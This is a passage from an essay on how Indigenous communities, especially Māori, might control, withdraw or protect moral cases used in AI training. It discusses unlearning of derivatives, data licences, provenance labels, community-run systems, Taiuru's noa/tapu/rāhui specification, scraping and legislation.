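The company can find all of these only if it has kept a record of where each one came from. For each variant, the record should give the number of the case it came from and the dimension that changed. It should also list everyone who received a copy and every training run that used it. Xu, Du and colleagues list a "missing derivative", hidden external copies and copies that nobody has updated among the ways a removal can fail.

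Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested what happens when a developer misses the derivatives. They trained small language models on questions and answers, then tried to remove some of them. In almost all the comparisons, the models' answers after unlearning stayed closer to the originals when the training data included paraphrases of the removed items than when it didn't. In a separate experiment on image models, they removed a picture and retrained from scratch, but could still recover a close likeness because similar pictures remained. A variant of a moral case changes a fact as well as some wording, so its effect may be weaker than a paraphrase's, but 15 variants would keep much of the story in the data.

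If the company searched for similar cases instead of keeping a record, it would delete the wrong ones. A neighbouring people might have contributed its own story about a borrowed net, which would look more like the seed case than the variant about an outboard motor does. The withdrawing community has a claim to that variant but not to its neighbours' story.

A record of descent can also reduce the retraining that SISA requires. If a company divided its data into 20 parts and scattered the seed case and its variants among them at random, they would land in about 11 parts on average, and the company would have to retrain about 11 models to remove them. If it used the record to keep them all in one part, it would have to retrain only one model.

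### Licences, labels and standards

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, uses its own Kaitiakitanga licence for language data (*kaitiaki* means roughly "guardian"). The University of British Columbia's *AI Reflections* describes how the broadcaster's Papa Reo project asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading words and phrases, and used the recordings to build transcription and pronunciation tools. The project lets people, companies and governments use the recordings, the models derived from them and the resulting tools only if their intentions fit Māori customs, protocols and values.

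The licence's main advantage for a case repository is that it covers derived models, so a company could not claim that its duties ended once training began. The condition about values is vague, and a court might struggle to apply it, but it lets the guardians judge uses that nobody foresaw when the licence was written.

The licence binds those who accept it in return for access. A company that copied the material from somewhere else would not have accepted it, so Te Hiku would probably have to rely on copyright. Copyright generally protects wording, not ideas, so it would do little to stop a language model from retelling a moral case in new words. So far, Te Hiku's control has depended largely on keeping its recordings. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) reports that Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted to buy them. Neither UBC nor *IKTRACE* reports that anyone has enforced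 the licence in court.

Azin and colleagues also mention that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which has strict rules against unauthorised data mining, demanded that AI repositories delete material someone had improperly extracted from it. They do not say whether the repositories complied. Even if they did, deletion would not have changed any model already trained on the material.

Other instruments depend more on goodwill. Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation, provides labels that communities can attach to records, for example to show who should receive credit or that the material is not for commercial use. An honest user can learn from the labels what the community expects, but they are not licences and are not binding by themselves. The engineering association IEEE has a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning where the data came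 from and who has authority over it. Withdrawing the net story would require this kind of record, but a developer can ignore the recommended practice unless a contract or law requires it.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, an African licence, gives people in Africa and other developing countries freer use of data and expects users in richer countries to share benefits with the community. Like Te Hiku's licence, it gives a community the most leverage over users who ask for the data. No court appears to have tested any of these instruments. A signed contract that forbids training on a repository's cases, or requires a separate adapter, would probably protect a community better than a label, because the community could at least sue the company that signed.

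### Systems that communities run themselves

If a community never hands over a copy of its cases, it doesn't have to enforce a promise about how that copy is used. At a gathering in July 2026 at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, graduates of a seven-week programme for Indigenous developers presented systems designed to run locally and send nothing outside the network. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes Portage, an education platform for teachers that was trained on cultural knowledge, and a dental app that stores health data locally. These were pitches from a short course, so they are better evidence of what people want to build than of what works.

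Other systems are closer to everyday use. Niiwin, a platform from the Canadian Indigenous technology company Animikii, lets an organisation decide which roles can see which data. A council could let teachers read the net story but not the account of a family's private quarrel. Animikii's founder told BetaKit that the company was looking at open-weight models that could work with the data fully offline. The University of Waikato has developed a synthetic voice for one Māori dialect from about 2,200 recorded sentences. Te Taka Keegan, who supervised the work, told Te Ao Māori News that such technology should stay within a people's own environment (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’*, 2026). An unrestricted award from Google helped pay for the voice, so a project under local control can still depend on a large company's money.

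Te Kāhui Raraunga's storage network, Te Pā Tūwatawata, limits who can open the files. RNZ's *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) explains that the network encrypts data in storage and in transit, and that only the group that submitted the data holds the keys. A foreign court that ordered the network to hand over a case would get a file it could not read. But an AI system can use a case only after it is decrypted, and anyone who sees the decrypted text can copy it. Encryption prevents the storage company from reading the well story, but a relative with the password could still expose it through carelessness.

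The larger drawback is that the cases would reach fewer people. If the net story stays on a server in the village, ChatGPT cannot use it to answer questions about borrowed nets, and a young person who has moved to the city may never use the village's system. A supporter of inclusion would say that this leaves the original gap open. The community could let an outside assistant send questions to its server and receive suitable cases in reply, but the company that runs the assistant could save them. If the server returned three cases at a time, the company could collect a set of 100 with as few as 34 questions. The community would need a contract that forbids saving the cases, and a limit on questions to make copying slow enough to notice.

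### The Māori specification of November 2026

In November 2026 Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in data and AI, presented a specification meant to turn principles of this kind into engineering requirements. He presented it in Wellington at the first Indigenous Tech Summit in Aotearoa New Zealand. Te Ao Māori News describes the document as the first operational specification of Māori data sovereignty and AI for a system developer. It has 80 mandatory design requirements, which come from Māori custom and Te Tiriti o Waitangi and apply at each stage of an AI system's life. An assessor can check a developer against them.

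The specification also sorts data into three classes. Developers can use *noa* data in an AI system without restriction. They must consult the guardians of *tapu* data before using it. *Rāhui* data is too sacred to enter an AI system, so it stays offline and the relevant Māori authority decides how to manage it. An earlier set of Māori data principles, on the website of Victoria University of Wellington, has only two classes, controlled (*tapu*) and open (*noa*). The *rāhui* class matters for AI because it excludes some data entirely, whereas a requirement to consult guardians implies that they could say yes.

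Only the Māori authority responsible for a case could classify it, and other peoples would need their own categories. But a rough application to moral cases might look like this:

| Class | A moral case that might belong there | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| *Noa* | A story about how to treat guests that a tribe has published for schools | Use it, with the source attached |
| *Tapu* | A quarrel between living relatives over who may farm a piece of land | Ask the guardians first and follow any conditions |
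| *Rāhui* | A judgement that depends on sacred knowledge about a burial place | Never put it into an AI system |

Cases don't always fit in one row. The land quarrel might depend on a grave that gives one family its claim. If the guardians left out the grave, the rest might be safe to share, but the judgement would no longer make sense. Several harmless cases can also reveal a sensitive one when read together. If a reader learned from one story that a man's sister married into a certain family, and from another which family lost its land, they could work out whose quarrel it was. Guardians would therefore need to consider the whole collection as well as each case.

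Variants should normally start in the same class as their seed case. Otherwise a company could take a quarrel over land that is classed as *tapu*, replace the land with a boat and treat the result as *noa*. The guardians might agree that some variants are harmless, but the company should have to ask them before reclassifying any.

The hardest problem arises when guardians reclassify a case. They might decide that a case they once considered *noa* should become *rāhui*, perhaps because outsiders have started to use it against the people it describes. Te Ao Māori News reports that the framework lets people withdraw their data and go elsewhere if a system is biased or racist against Māori. The company can comply if the case is only stored in a database, but if it has trained a model on the case, the case can still influence the model after the company returns its copy. Permission to train is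 therefore permanent in practice, so it would be sensible for guardians to decide separately, for each *noa* or *tapu* case, whether an AI system may look it up and whether anyone may train a model on it.

"Mandatory" here means that a developer who adopts the specification must meet every requirement, but no law obliges anyone to adopt it. Taiuru designed it for Māori-owned companies willing to commit to protecting Māori data, and it is still at an early stage. He also describes organisations that deny holding Māori data because they never labelled it, a problem that arises before any data can be classified. His example is a DNA collection in which 15% of the samples might come from Māori. A company that has scraped the web could deny holding a community's moral cases for the same reason.

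### Whether scraping defeats these protections

Critics can reasonably ask what these measures achieve if AI companies take whatever they find. Automated scrapers can collect material regardless of its labels and without its guardians' agreement. UBC warns that anything open access is likely to end up in training data, including old research collected without consent. Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, the young Māori author on AI governance, says the biggest risk she has identified is that companies such as OpenAI take Māori data. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), she adds that these companies reduce tribal dialects to one standard Māori. The rules may even reward bad behaviour, since a company can scrape the data and avoid the 80 requirements it would face if it asked permission.

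This objection is strong for material already on the web but much weaker for moral cases that people have only spoken aloud. A scraper cannot copy a quarrel that an elder has described to his family but nobody has recorded. Collecting such a case puts it at risk, so the community can set conditions before that happens. A repository that published everything openly, as many research projects do, would lose that advantage. Keeping the cases on the community's server would preserve most of it, although a single leaked copy could end up in any number of training sets.

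Licences may still help against a scraper, because they give a community written grounds for demanding deletion, as the Algonquian project did. Proving that a company used a case would be difficult, because a model can produce something similar without having seen the original, as the Spiderman example suggests. An answer that merely agrees with the village about the goats is therefore not evidence of copying, though one that repeated an odd detail from the village's version would be much better evidence.

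A community also has some power over a company that wants to come back. Moral cases go out of date, and a developer needs the community's cooperation to get new ones or to have its variants checked. The community could release ten cases first and see what happens to them before offering more. This works only on companies that value the relationship, and a company that needs just one set of cases has less reason to behave well.

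Legislation could bind the others. In August 2026 New Zealand's Human Rights Commission said that Māori data sovereignty must be central to how the country develops and governs AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Commission calls for human rights-centred, Te Tiriti focus to AI*. The Commission's statement is a recommendation, and Mikaere describes the country's legal protections in this area as quite young. Even a strong New Zealand law might be hard to apply to a company that trained its model in another country.

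A community can no longer fully control cases that outsiders published long ago, such as those in *The Cheyenne Way*. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, told Te Ao Māori News that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are working out how to bring back data that others have taken about their land and water, and how to host it on their own land. Repatriating data this way leaves the copies elsewhere in place, but it gives the community a version that it can correct, add to, and point people to when they ask which version to trust.
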